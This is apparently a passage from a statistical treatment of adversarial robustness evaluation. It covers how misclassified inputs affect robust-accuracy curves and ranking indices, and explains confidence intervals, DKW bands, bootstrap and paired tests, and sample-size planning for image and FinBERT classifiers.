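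The gap between R and R_c never exceeds the error rate. The other two networks mislabelled at most five test images of any digit, so their class curves can be at most five percentage points too low. For the eights on relu_4_1024, the curve can be up to 17 points too low. In the class-level study, Bosman and colleagues found significant differences between most pairs of classes on every network. For the two accurate networks, misclassified images can account for only a small part of any large difference.

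The study's overall figures show how easily the two conventions get mixed. At ε = 0.012, it reports robust accuracies of 94.8% for mnist-net and 93.9% for relu_4_1024. The second figure can't be a share of all images, because relu_4_1024 correctly classified only 93.5% of the test images and 92.9% of the training images before any perturbation. If both figures leave out misclassified images, multiplying each by the network's test accuracy gives 92.4% and 87.8% as shares of all images, which widens the gap between the networks from 0.9 to 4.6 points.

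If the concern is that perturbed inputs lead to more wrong decisions for people in some groups than in others, R for each group is the right measure. Nanda and colleagues also want attackers to have no reason to prefer targets from one group, and R_c is the right measure for that. An audit that reports each group's accuracy and R_c covers both concerns.

### Ranking classifiers by area

Many comparisons reduce a whole curve to one number. AUREC, the area under the robust accuracy curve up to some largest perturbation size T, is the mean distance over all inputs, with any distance above T counted as T. Misclassified inputs add nothing to it, so

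AUREC = a × m,

where m is the same capped mean among the correctly classified inputs. As with the two groups above, a larger mean distance can make up for a lower accuracy.

The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues compares a defence's area with that of a hypothetical classifier, the defence frontier, which has the best distance in the pool on every image x:

d*(x) = max over classifiers f in the pool of d_f(x),

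where d_f(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that their attack ensemble finds for f. The index is

DOI(f) = AUREC_f / AUREC_frontier.

T is the largest of the best distances, so it never truncates a real distance. The index lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if f matches the best distance on every image.

When f misclassifies an image, its distance on that image counts as zero, but the frontier still uses the largest distance any classifier achieves there. An error therefore lowers f's score more if another classifier is very robust on that image, and doesn't lower it if every classifier gets the image wrong. In the original 100-input illustration, where B has a distance of 1 on every hard input, B's distances form the frontier, with a mean of 2.2. B scores 1 and A scores 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. An index based on mean distances over correctly classified inputs would rank A first,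 because A's mean is 3 and B's is 2.2.

The table shows the highest scores, in percent, among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences. Each network is named after the first author on the paper that introduced it.

| Norm | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Zhong, 72.2 | Maini, 64.6 | Jiang, 63.4 |
| ℓ1 | Jiang, 81.9 | Rade, 64.1 | Maini, 60.0 |
| ℓ2 | Rade, 82.0 | Sehwag, 74.2 | Jiang, 73.9 |
| ℓ∞ | Gowal, 87.7 | Cui, 83.8 | Wang, 83.7 |

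The network that ranks first under each norm was trained against perturbations measured in that norm. Such a network can rank much lower under other norms. The network by Gowal and colleagues ranks first under ℓ∞ but 13th, 14th and 16th under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the network by Jiang and colleagues falls from first under ℓ1 to 16th under ℓ∞. The order is more consistent on ImageNet, where one network by Singh and colleagues ranks first under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and another from the same group ranks first under ℓ∞.

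No winner scores close to 100%, because different networks have the largest distance on different images. The percentages aren't comparable between norms, since each norm has its own frontier. Adding a strong classifier to the pool raises the frontier and lowers the existing scores, but their order stays the same because they all have the same larger denominator. In this respect the index is safer than the common correct set, where a new classifier can reverse the order of two old ones.

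The distances found by an attack are upper bounds on the minimal distances. A stronger attack lowers both areas in the ratio, so a score can rise or fall. When Scionis and colleagues raised the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 per image, the ℓ0 score of the network by Maini and colleagues rose from 60.8 to 64.6, while the score of a network by Zhong and colleagues fell from 60.3 to 56.8, moving it from third place to fourth. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the networks ranked in the same order at every number of queries.

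### Why accuracy cancels for attacks but not for defences

Accuracy cancels in the Attack Optimality Index because, as noted earlier, all the attacks face the same classifier. If attack A finds a mean distance of m_A on the correctly classified images and the pool finds m_pool, with distances capped at ε_min, then

AOI(A) = (a·ε_min − a·m_A) / (a·ε_min − a·m_pool) = (ε_min − m_A) / (ε_min − m_pool).

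In the earlier example with five images, this gives (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or about 0.92, as before. Adding a hundred misclassified images to the test set would not change this value.

For two defences f and g, the corresponding ratio is

DOI(f) / DOI(g) = (a_f m_f) / (a_g m_g).

When two classifiers are compared, their accuracies cancel only if they are equal. Ranking defences therefore requires either including misclassified images with a perturbation size of zero or multiplying each robustness curve by its classifier's accuracy afterwards. Misclassified images can be discarded to save time when testing attacks on a single classifier, because its accuracy is the same for every attack.

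### The Robustness Margin

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose summarizing the curve by fixing a permitted share of failures, σ, and reporting the perturbation size, ε, at which the classifier reaches it, rather than fixing ε and reporting the share of failures. They suggest σ = 0.05 as a common choice and argue that practitioners find it easier to choose a tolerable error rate than a value of ε.

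The margin ε_σ is a quantile of the critical ε values of correctly classified inputs, so it satisfies

R_c(ε_σ) = σ.

The margin is computed only from correctly classified inputs, so each network may be tested on different images. For a network with accuracy a, the share of all inputs that fail at the margin is 1 − a(1 − σ), which is larger than σ unless the network is perfectly accurate. At σ = 0.05, this share is about 11% for a network with 94% accuracy and 43% for one with 60%. Someone who chose this σ because they could tolerate 5% of decisions being wrong would get far more errors than they allowed for.

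A low quantile is especially sensitive to conditioning on correct classification because it depends on the most fragile correct decisions, which are the most likely to become errors if the classifier gets slightly worse. Suppose six of 100 correctly classified inputs have a distance of 1 and the rest have distances of at least 10. The margin at σ = 0.05 is 1. If the classifier mislabelled those six inputs, they would be excluded and the margin would rise to at least 10.

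Kielhöfer and colleagues tested the measure on the three networks from the class-level study. At σ = 0.05, they found mnist-net and relu_4_1024 equally robust, and both more robust than the third network. But in the class-level study, mnist-net mislabelled 25 of the 1,000 test images and relu_4_1024 mislabelled 65. With those error rates, 7.4% of all inputs fail on mnist-net and 11.2% fail on relu_4_1024 at the same margin.

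To limit failures among all inputs to a share t, one has to choose a different σ for each classifier:

σ = 1 − (1 − t)/a.

For t = 0.05, this gives about 0.026 for mnist-net. For relu_4_1024 it is negative, because the network gets 6.5% of the images wrong even without perturbation, so no perturbation size meets the requirement. The two networks were tied before, but mnist-net is clearly better on this measure. At larger perturbations, relu_4_1024 does better. At ε = 0.04, it withstands every perturbation on 71.9% of images, compared with 40.4% for mnist-net, and the difference in accuracy is far too small to reverse that lead.

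## Confidence intervals, bands and tests for robustness curves

Many published gaps in robust accuracy are only a point or two wide, and a fresh sample of inputs could easily reverse them. To judge such gaps, one needs to know how far a curve from a finite sample can lie from the population's curve. Suppose for now that every distance is exact, so that sampling is the only source of error. (Attacks and verifiers add errors of their own, which extra images don't remove.)

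### Intervals at one perturbation size

Each input either fails within ε or doesn't. If ε is fixed before the results are seen, the number of failures k among n independently drawn inputs therefore has a binomial distribution with failure probability p = R(ε). The estimate is p̂ = k/n, and the simple 95% interval described earlier is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where the square root is the estimated standard error. This interval works badly when p̂ is close to 0 or 1. If 3 of 100 inputs fail, it includes negative failure rates, and if none fail, it has zero width.

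Two better intervals consist of the values of p that are compatible with the observed count. Wilson's interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, where p itself determines the standard error. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the p at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%.

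| Failures among 100 inputs | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true p in at least 95% of samples whatever p is, and usually in more, so it tends to be slightly too wide. Wilson's interval has coverage close to 95% on average, but below 95% for some values of p. Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice when a guarantee is needed, and Wilson's is fine for a plot.

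When no input fails, a simple formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure among n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is slightly below ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. Zero failures among 100 inputs therefore rule out failure rates above 3% with 95% confidence, and zero among 1,000 rule out rates above 0.3%. The table has 3.6% for 100 inputs because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for each side. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, give the same limit for attacks on a text classifier. They warn that it applies only to the attack procedure that produced the zeros, since a better search might have found failures.

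Bosman and colleagues found that, at ε = 0.012, mnist-net withstood every perturbation on all 99 training images it classified correctly. By the 3/n rule, up to 3% of such images could still fail. The verifier could prove one of the 99 correctly classified test images safe only up to ε = 0.005.

### A band for the whole curve

Joining the ends of 95% confidence intervals drawn at every ε gives a strip around the estimated curve. This strip contains the whole true curve in far fewer than 95% of samples, because each interval has a 5% chance of missing and a single miss leaves part of the curve outside the strip. With ten independent intervals, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Estimates at neighbouring values of ε come from the same inputs and tend to err together, so there are fewer separate chances to miss, but a curve has many more than ten points. In a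 large sample, the strip misses the true curve somewhere in the range where the true curve's height is between 10% and 90% about half the time.

A confidence band contains the whole curve, at every ε at once, with a stated probability. The standard band comes from an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW) proved in 1956. If R̂ is the empirical curve from n independent inputs, then for every t > 0

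P(largest gap between R̂(ε) and R(ε) over all ε > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

The original proof had an unspecified constant in place of the first 2, and Massart showed in 1990 that 2 is enough. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives the half-width of the band,

√(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the half-width is about 1.36/√n. The table compares this half-width with 1.96 standard errors at a single ε, both in percentage points.

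| Inputs | Band, at every ε | One ε, where R = 50% | One ε, where R = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 | ±9.8 | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±3.1 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 | ±0.4 |

The inequality holds for any sample size and any shape of curve, including one that starts with a jump at zero because of misclassified inputs. In the middle of the curve, the band is only about 40% wider than an interval at one ε. Its width is the same everywhere, so it is much wider than necessary at the ends. If 3 of 100 inputs fail at some small ε, the band there runs from 0% to 16.6%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. A good plot shows the band around the curve and a binomial interval at any ε that the evaluators chose in advance, such as 8/255.

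A band also stays valid when readers choose ε after seeing the plot. For example, Risse and colleagues found on 10,000 images that the curves for adversarial training and KW cross, with a gap of 5 points at ε = 1/255 and 11 points in the other direction at ε = 4/255. Two 97.5% bands, each with a half-width of 1.5 points, contain both true curves with at least 95% probability. The bands don't overlap at either ε, so the crossing is real at that confidence level, even though nobody specified those two values beforehand.

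To guarantee that a classifier fails no more often than claimed, we only need to limit how far R can lie above R̂, so the one-sided half-width √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) is enough. At 95% confidence with 100 inputs, this is 12.2 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the two-sided half-width. *Center Smoothing* (2021) uses a one-sided bound of this type for networks whose outputs are images or other structured objects. It adds random noise to an input many times and finds a radius around a central output that contains a share q of the sampled outputs. With confidence 1 − α, the share of all the outputs the noise could produce that lie within this radius is greater than q minus the half-width.

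### Intervals for the median and the mean

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use the DKW band to get intervals for quantiles. Statistical model checking estimates properties of a probabilistic system by simulating it many times, but their method works for any list of independent values, including distances.

The median distance is the ε at which R reaches 0.5. If the true curve lies within the band, the median lies between the ε at which the upper edge reaches 0.5 and the ε at which the lower edge does. With 100 inputs, the ends of this interval are the 37th and 64th smallest distances. With 1,000 inputs, they are the 458th and 543rd.

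An interval for the median alone can be narrower than the one from the band. If no distances are tied, the number of inputs with distances at or below the true median is binomial with p = 0.5, which for 100 inputs gives an interval from the 40th to the 61st smallest distance. Budde and colleagues stress the band's advantage that its intervals for all quantiles hold simultaneously, without dividing the 5% error between them.

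The band is nearly useless for low quantiles in small samples. The Robustness Margin of Kielhöfer and colleagues at σ = 0.05 is the 5% quantile of the distances among correctly classified inputs. With 100 such inputs, the band shows only that the margin lies between zero and the 19th smallest distance. A binomial interval is narrower, running from the smallest distance to the 11th smallest, but it is still wide. With samples of this size, only a very large difference between two estimated margins is meaningful.

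More data doesn't always narrow the interval for a quantile. Budde and colleagues give the example of a quantity that equals 1 half the time and 2 the other half. Its median is 1, but its curve is flat at exactly 0.5 between the two values. Any valid band allows the true curve to be slightly below 0.5 there, so the upper limit for the median remains 2 however large the sample. Similarly, if a robustness curve is nearly flat around 0.5, a small vertical error becomes a large horizontal one.

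The band gives an upper limit on the mean distance only if the distances have a known maximum. Otherwise, the small share of inputs that the band leaves unaccounted for could have arbitrarily large distances. If an evaluation counts every distance above T as T, the mean is the area between R and 1 from 0 to T, and the band determines it to within T times the band's half-width. For 100 inputs, this margin is 0.136T, which is usually much wider than necessary.

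### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives confidence intervals where no convenient formula exists, such as for the area under a curve or the ratio of two areas. It treats the sample as the population. One draws n inputs at random with replacement from the n measured inputs, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the quantity. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values is the 95% confidence interval.

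For the five images with distances 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14, one such draw might be 0, 3, 3, 9 and 14. The mean falls from 6.2 to 5.8 and the median from 5 to 3. Five images are far too few for a useful interval, but the calculation is the same for a thousand. The draws also give a band around the original curve. Each draw has a largest vertical gap between its curve and the original, and the 95th percentile of these gaps is the band's half-width.

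The bootstrap can't represent inputs that the sample lacks. If none of 100 inputs fails at some ε, none fails in any redrawn sample either, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, although the 3/n rule allows failure rates up to 3%. The bootstrap also works poorly for the smallest distance in the population. About 63% of redrawn samples contain the smallest measured distance, and none contains a smaller one. The bootstrap interval therefore never extends below the observed minimum, although for safety it matters how much smaller the true minimum could be.

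Medians of distances on a coarse grid are also a problem, because the recalculated median jumps between a few grid values. If the inputs are not independent, for instance because a test set contains several photographs of the same traffic sign, redrawing single photographs makes the interval too narrow, and one should redraw whole groups of related photographs instead. Such dependence also makes the binomial intervals and the DKW band too narrow.

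### A band for a text classifier

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the DKW inequality to FinBERT, a network that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The attacker paraphrases a sentence, and a second network, Sentence-BERT, measures how far the paraphrase is from the original in meaning. This semantic distance replaces the norm. They use a linear approximation around each sentence to calculate Z, the smallest semantic distance at which FinBERT's prediction can change. The attackability curve at a budget η is the share of sentences with Z below η.

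They prove that, for a fixed classifier and n independent sentences, with probability at least 1 − δ the empirical attackability curve is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one at every η. The attackability curve is a cumulative distribution function, apart from a strict inequality, so this is the DKW band with Z as the distance.

The theorem does not use the true labels, so the attackability curve is a prediction-change curve. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define a separate "robust risk" which, like R, counts misclassified inputs as errors even at perturbation size zero.

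The distinction disappears in their experiment because they kept only the 190 of 200 sampled sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly. The curve they estimated is therefore conditional on correct classification, and its confidence band has a half-width of 1.36/√190, or 9.9 percentage points. The curve also applies only to clear-cut sentences, because they sampled from those on which every human annotator agreed.

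The estimated curve rises to about 76%. A second version, based on generated paraphrases of 185 sentences, rises to about 97% with a half-width of 10.0 points. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude that the two curves have similar shapes and overlapping bands. But if both final heights refer to the same budget, the bands do not overlap there, because the lower one ends at 85.9% and the upper one starts at 87.0%. Overlap would be weak evidence of agreement anyway, because bands this wide overlap even when the curves are 19 points apart.

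### Choosing a classifier on the same sample

The DKW inequality applies to a classifier chosen without looking at the sample. Suppose that 20 classifiers all have R(ε) = 0.5, and that a developer measures each on its own sample of 100 inputs and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. That estimate is typically about 0.41, so the classifier looks nine percentage points more robust than it is, and an ordinary confidence interval around 0.41 would often exclude the true value.

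For a fixed list of m classifiers, if each classifier's band has an error probability of α/m, all m bands hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The half-width becomes √(ln(2m/α)/(2n)). For the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues ranked on 1,000 images, this means ±5.8 points instead of ±4.3, and the wider band is valid for whichever defence ranks first. The guarantee holds even though all 20 were tested on the same images.

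Training chooses from infinitely many classifiers, so dividing α among them is impossible. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a uniform bound for this case. It covers every classifier in a class and every budget at once, with a half-width of

C·√((v·ln(en) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, e is the base of natural logarithms, and v is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. Here it is the largest number of inputs that the class can split into attackable and safe ones in every possible way. A more flexible class has more chances to fit the accidents of a particular sample, so the bound has to be wider.

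They consider networks in which only the final linear layer varies, and show that v grows at most in proportion to d, the number of values that layer receives. The resulting bound replaces v with d + 2, and d is 768 for FinBERT. With 190 sentences and 95% confidence, the square root in the bound is about 5. Two shares can differ by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative unless C is below 0.2. Even if C were 1, reaching ±10 points would take more than a million sentences.

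The practical alternative, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also mention, is to choose the classifier on one part of the data and estimate its curve on another. They use the narrow band for FinBERT because its final layer was already fixed. But FinBERT's developer trained it on sentences from the same collection, so the 190 sentences may include some of its training data, and the narrow band may not strictly apply.

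In one dimension, the DKW inequality alone can bound the estimation error for a whole family of classifiers. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses it for classifiers on a line whose decision boundaries consist of at most k points. For these classifiers, the inputs of one class that a perturbation of size ε can push across a boundary form a limited number of intervals. The probability of an interval is the difference between two values of a distribution function, so one band for each class of inputs bounds the error for all such classifiers and all ε. Nothing this simple is available for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

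### Two classifiers on the same inputs

Scionis and colleagues report that, at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network by Cui and colleagues (C4) has 67.9% robust accuracy and the one by Gowal and colleagues (C6) has 66.7%. The gap is 1.2 points, or 12 of 1,000 images. They tested both networks on the same images, and many images are easy or hard for both, so the estimate of the gap is more precise than it would be from two separate samples, where its standard error would be 2.1 points.

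McNemar's test uses only the images on which the two networks differ. Let b be the number on which only the first network withstands the attack, and c the number on which only the second does. The gap in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n. If the two networks were equally robust at this ε in the population, each differing image would be equally likely to favour either one. Given b + c, b would then have a binomial distribution with p = 0.5. For large counts, one can compare (b − c)/√(b + c) with 1.96.

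Suppose that C4 and C6 differed on 100 of the 1,000 images, with 56 favouring C4 and 44 favouring C6. The test statistic is 12/√100, or 1.2, and the exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.27, so the gap is not significant. The 95% interval for C4's lead runs from −0.8 to 3.2 percentage points.

The split of 56 to 44 is invented, since the published totals give only the difference of 12. If only 30 images separated the networks, 21 to 9, the same 1.2-point gap would be significant, with a p-value of 0.04. With 32 images, 22 to 10, the gap would just miss significance at the 5% level. Two accuracy figures from the same images are therefore not enough to test a gap, and an evaluation should also state how many images separate the models, which takes no extra computation.

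Scionis and colleagues report no sampling intervals for robust accuracy or for their two indices. Some values in the paper have a ±, such as a mean Attack Optimality Index of 99.57 ± 0.21 under ℓ∞, but these describe how much the index varies between the 13 held-out models. They don't show how much any model's result would change with another sample of 1,000 images.

Over the whole curve, the order of the two networks reverses, and C6 leads by 3.9 points on the Defense Optimality Index. A paired bootstrap can assess whether this gap could be due to sampling. It resamples images, keeping all the models' distances for each image together, and each time recalculates both curves, their difference at each ε, the defence frontier and the two indices. The spread of the recalculated gaps then accounts for easy images raising both curves. Resampling separately for each model would lose that connection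 and usually make the interval too wide.

A rough calculation suggests that 1,000 images might be enough here. If the difference between the two networks' distances on an image had a standard deviation of half the frontier's mean distance, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 points, and a gap of 3.9 points would be significant. The real standard deviation may be larger or smaller, but one can calculate it from the distances used to compute the index.

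Testing many pairs of defences also produces false positives. With 20 equally robust defences, about nine or ten of the 190 pairs would reach the 5% significance level by chance. Ranking 20 defences therefore requires a stricter threshold for each pair, or confidence bands that hold for all 20 simultaneously.

### Training images against test images

A paired test doesn't work when the curves come from different inputs. The usual choice is then the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical distance between two empirical distribution functions:

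D = largest value of |F̂₁(ε) − F̂₂(ε)| over all ε.

If both samples are reasonably large and come from the same continuous distribution, D exceeds about 1.36·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) in only 5% of cases. The one-sample version compares one empirical distribution function with a fully specified distribution, so it can be used to check whether distances follow a particular formula. The distributions inside the DKW band are nearly the same as those this test would not reject.

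Bosman and colleagues used the two-sample test to compare the critical ε values of training and test images for their 12 MNIST networks, and found no significant difference for any network. They conclude that the distribution on training images is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. If that is right, developers could measure robustness without setting aside test images.

The samples are too small to support this. With 100 images on each side, D has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant. For the network nn, which classified only 80 training images and 76 test images correctly, the threshold is about 22 points. A network could be 10 points less robust on test images at some ε, which would matter to most users, and the test would usually miss it. The critical values also lie on a grid with many ties, which makes the standard threshold stricter than necessary and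 smaller differences even harder to detect.

In ten of the 12 networks, the mean critical ε is lower on test images than on training images, and in the other two it is equal to three decimal places. On average it is about 7% lower. These results are not independent, because all the networks used the same two sets of images, and the 100 test images may happen to be slightly harder. Treating the results as independent would make the difference look far more significant than it is. For relu_9_200, the mean is 0.072 on training images and 0.067 on test images, and the standard deviation on training images is 0.038. The standard error of the difference is about 0.0055, so a gap of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible both with no difference and with a modest one in the direction that overfitting would produce.

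An interval for the difference between the training and test curves is more informative than a nonsignificant hypothesis test. With 100 images from each set, the interval would extend about 19 percentage points above and below the observed difference at every ε. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 1,500 images from each set. Until someone measures that many, curves from training images are a poor substitute for curves from test images.

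Bosman and colleagues also compared their 100 training images with 400 others for five of the networks. The p-values range from 0.30 to 0.995, and the means differ by at most 0.005. These results suggest that large errors are unlikely, but the test rejects only when D exceeds about 15 points. Whether a relatively small number of inputs gives a reliable distribution, as they claim more broadly, depends on how much precision the user needs. A curve from 100 images supports a statement such as "about half of these images fail by ε = 0.06", plus or minus 14 points.

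The two-sample test also assumes that the samples are independent, which is reasonable for training and test images. Bosman and colleagues also apply it to two sets of bounds on the same images: the largest ε that the verifier proved safe and the smallest ε at which it found an adversarial example. They treat the absence of a significant difference as a sign that the distances are precise. For the FGSM-trained version of relu_4_1024, the p-value on test images is 1.000, even though the upper bound is larger than the lower bound on every image. The two bounds rise and fall together across images, so the random variation in the difference between their curves is much smaller than the test assumes, and a high p-value is little evidence that the gap is small. The test is unnecessary here, because subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives the gap for each image.

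## How accuracy determines the number of usable inputs

The width of a confidence band depends on the number of distances used to estimate the curve. For the conditional curve R_c, this is the number of correctly classified inputs, K, which is unknown until the classifier has labelled the sample. Each of N independently drawn inputs is classified correctly with probability a, so K has a binomial distribution with mean aN and standard deviation √(Na(1 − a)).

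Given K, the DKW band applies to R_c with a half-width of about 1.36/√K. Since K is usually close to aN, this is roughly

1.36/√(aN) = (1/√a) · 1.36/√N.

At accuracy a, the conditional band is 1/√a times as wide as a band from N usable inputs. This factor is 1.03 at 95% accuracy and 2 at 25%.

Bosman and colleagues ran their 12 networks on the same 100 MNIST test images. The network net 256x2 labelled all 100 correctly, so its band has a half-width of 13.6 points. The network nn labelled only 76 correctly, so its half-width is 15.6 points. Many more images are lost on CIFAR-10, where the curves for test images use only 17 to 59 images per network. With 17 images, the half-width is 33 points, which is too wide for almost any purpose. These losses are partly due to low accuracy, but the verifier also failed on many correctly classified images.

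### Planning a sample

Setting the half-width √(ln(2/0.05)/(2K)) to the desired value and solving for K gives the required number of correctly classified inputs, which is 738 for a half-width of 5 points. Dividing K by the accuracy a gives the sample size that yields K correctly classified inputs on average, about 777 at 95% accuracy and 1,476 at 50%. About half of all samples of that size will fall slightly short, so the last column of the table gives sizes, rounded up, that yield at least 738 correctly classified inputs with a probability of at least 95%.

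| Clean accuracy | Half-width for R_c from 1,000 inputs | Inputs that yield 738 correct on average | Inputs for a 95% chance of 738 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.4 points | 777 | 790 |
| 80% | 4.8 points | 923 | 950 |
| 50% | 6.1 points | 1,476 | 1,540 |
| 20% | 9.6 points | 3,690 | 3,900 |

The number of attacks is about the same in every row because only correctly classified inputs need one. A less accurate classifier requires more labelled inputs, but these take little effort to obtain if a labelled test set already exists.

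One can keep drawing inputs until the classifier has labelled n of them correctly, instead of fixing N. The band's width is then known in advance, but the number of draws is random, with mean n/a and standard deviation √(n(1 − a))/a. For 738 correct inputs at 50% accuracy, the mean is 1,476 draws and the standard deviation is about 38. With the nn network, it would have taken about 132 MNIST images to get 100 labelled correctly.

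Both designs give valid estimates of R_c because the decision to stop depends only on which labels are correct, not on the distances. Stopping when the curve looks good enough could bias it. The second design slightly inflates the accuracy estimate n/N, since the last input drawn is always classified correctly. If sampling stopped at the first correct input, a classifier with 50% accuracy would appear to have 69% on average. The unbiased estimate is (n − 1)/(N − 1), but the difference is negligible for hundreds of inputs.

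Fixing N is usually better for comparing classifiers, because all of them are then evaluated on the same images and paired tests remain possible. If images are instead drawn until each classifier has 738 correct inputs, the less accurate classifiers need images from further down the list, on which the others were never evaluated.

Using equal numbers of correct inputs also doesn't remove selection bias. In the earlier 100-input illustration, if we collected 738 correct inputs for each classifier, A's would still all be easy, and the larger sample would make the comparison more precise but still misleading.

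In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare the models in each group on the same images. For their main reference ranking, they attack only the images that every model in the group classifies correctly.

### What misclassified inputs contribute

A misclassified input cannot be used to estimate R_c but is fully informative about R, and one forward pass is enough to identify it. Evaluators therefore usually attack only correctly classified images, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes.

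The saving can be large. Wang and colleagues report that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to process 1,000 images for one large ImageNet network on an H100 graphics card, or 19 seconds per image. Samples therefore often contain about 1,000 images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per model.

Suppose a classifier has 50% accuracy and R_c(ε) = 0.2, which gives a robust accuracy of 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, only the 500 or so that the classifier gets right need to be attacked. All 1,000 still count toward the estimate of robust accuracy, so its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or 1.55 percentage points.

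Low accuracy therefore affects the two curves in opposite ways. If a is known, an error of 5 points in R_c becomes an error of 5a points in R, because 1 − R = a(1 − R_c). Estimating R to within 5 points at every ε then takes 738a² attacked inputs, which is 666 at 95% accuracy and 185 at 50%. In practice a is also estimated, but the estimate can be very precise.

### Estimating accuracy and robustness separately

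Since labels are cheap and attacks are expensive, it makes sense to collect far more labels than attacks. The two-stage design has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on M labelled inputs and record the share it gets right, â.
2. Choose n of the correctly classified inputs at random, attack them, and record the share that withstand perturbations of size ε. This share estimates 1 − R_c(ε).
3. Multiply the two shares to estimate robust accuracy.

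The first share has variance a(1 − a)/M and the second has variance R_c(1 − R_c)/n. A small error in the first changes the product by 1 − R_c times as much, and a small error in the second changes it by a times as much. The two errors are independent, because however many inputs the classifier gets right, the n attacked ones are a random draw from the same population. The variance of the product is therefore approximately

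a²R_c(1 − R_c)/n + (1 − R_c)²a(1 − a)/M.

(The exact expression adds the product of the two variances, which is tiny.) The table shows what this gives for the classifier with a = 0.5 and R_c = 0.2.

| | Single sample | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs, M | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attacked inputs, n | 500 | 500 |
| Variance from R_c | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Variance from a | 0.00016 | 0.000016 |
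| Standard error of robust accuracy | 1.55 points | 0.98 points |

Two thirds of the variance in the single-sample estimate comes from uncertainty about accuracy, and 9,000 extra labels remove most of that uncertainty. A single sample would need 2,500 inputs and 1,250 attacks to match the two-stage result.

Estimating clean accuracy from the whole test set instead of a sample improves the robust accuracy estimate only slightly for accurate classifiers, because their clean accuracy varies little between samples. For the top RobustBench network, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, a sample of 1,000 images requires about 937 attacks and gives a standard error of 1.39 percentage points for robust accuracy. Estimating clean accuracy from all 10,000 labelled images lowers this error only to 1.27 points.

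Let A = a²R_c(1 − R_c) and B = (1 − R_c)²a(1 − a). If an attack takes c times as many queries as a label, the variance for a given total number of queries is lowest when the ratio of labels to attacks, M/n, is √(cB/A). In the example B/A is 4, so if each attack makes 4,000 queries, the best ratio is about 126 labels per attacked input. For 500 attacks that is 63,000 labels, more than most test sets contain, so in practice it is best to label the whole test set.

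Bosman and colleagues report each network's accuracy on the full MNIST test set, which this calculation needs. For nn at an ε where R_c is 0.5, the standard error of robust accuracy is 4.9 points when estimated from the 100 images alone. Multiplying the conditional share among the 76 correctly classified images by the full test set's accuracy of 75.7% lowers the standard error to 4.3 points. The full test set's accuracy is appropriate because the aim is to estimate the population's curve rather than the sample's.

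The same multiplication at every ε gives the whole curve, 1 − â(1 − R̂_c(ε)), where â is the estimated accuracy and R̂_c is the estimated conditional curve. With 500 attacks and 10,000 labels, a simple confidence band around this curve can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the conditional curve and 2.5% for the accuracy. Adding the two margins gives up to 4.4 points, no better than the 4.3 points from a single sample of 1,000. This sum assumes that both errors reach their limits in the same direction. A bootstrap that redraws both the labels and the attacked inputs avoids that assumption and keeps more of the advantage of estimating accuracy separately.

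The design works only if the attacked inputs are a random sample of the correctly classified ones. Attacking only the most confidently classified images, or dropping those on which the attack is slow, would bias the estimate of R_c, and labeling more inputs would not remove that bias.

### Predicting robustness from the classifier's scores

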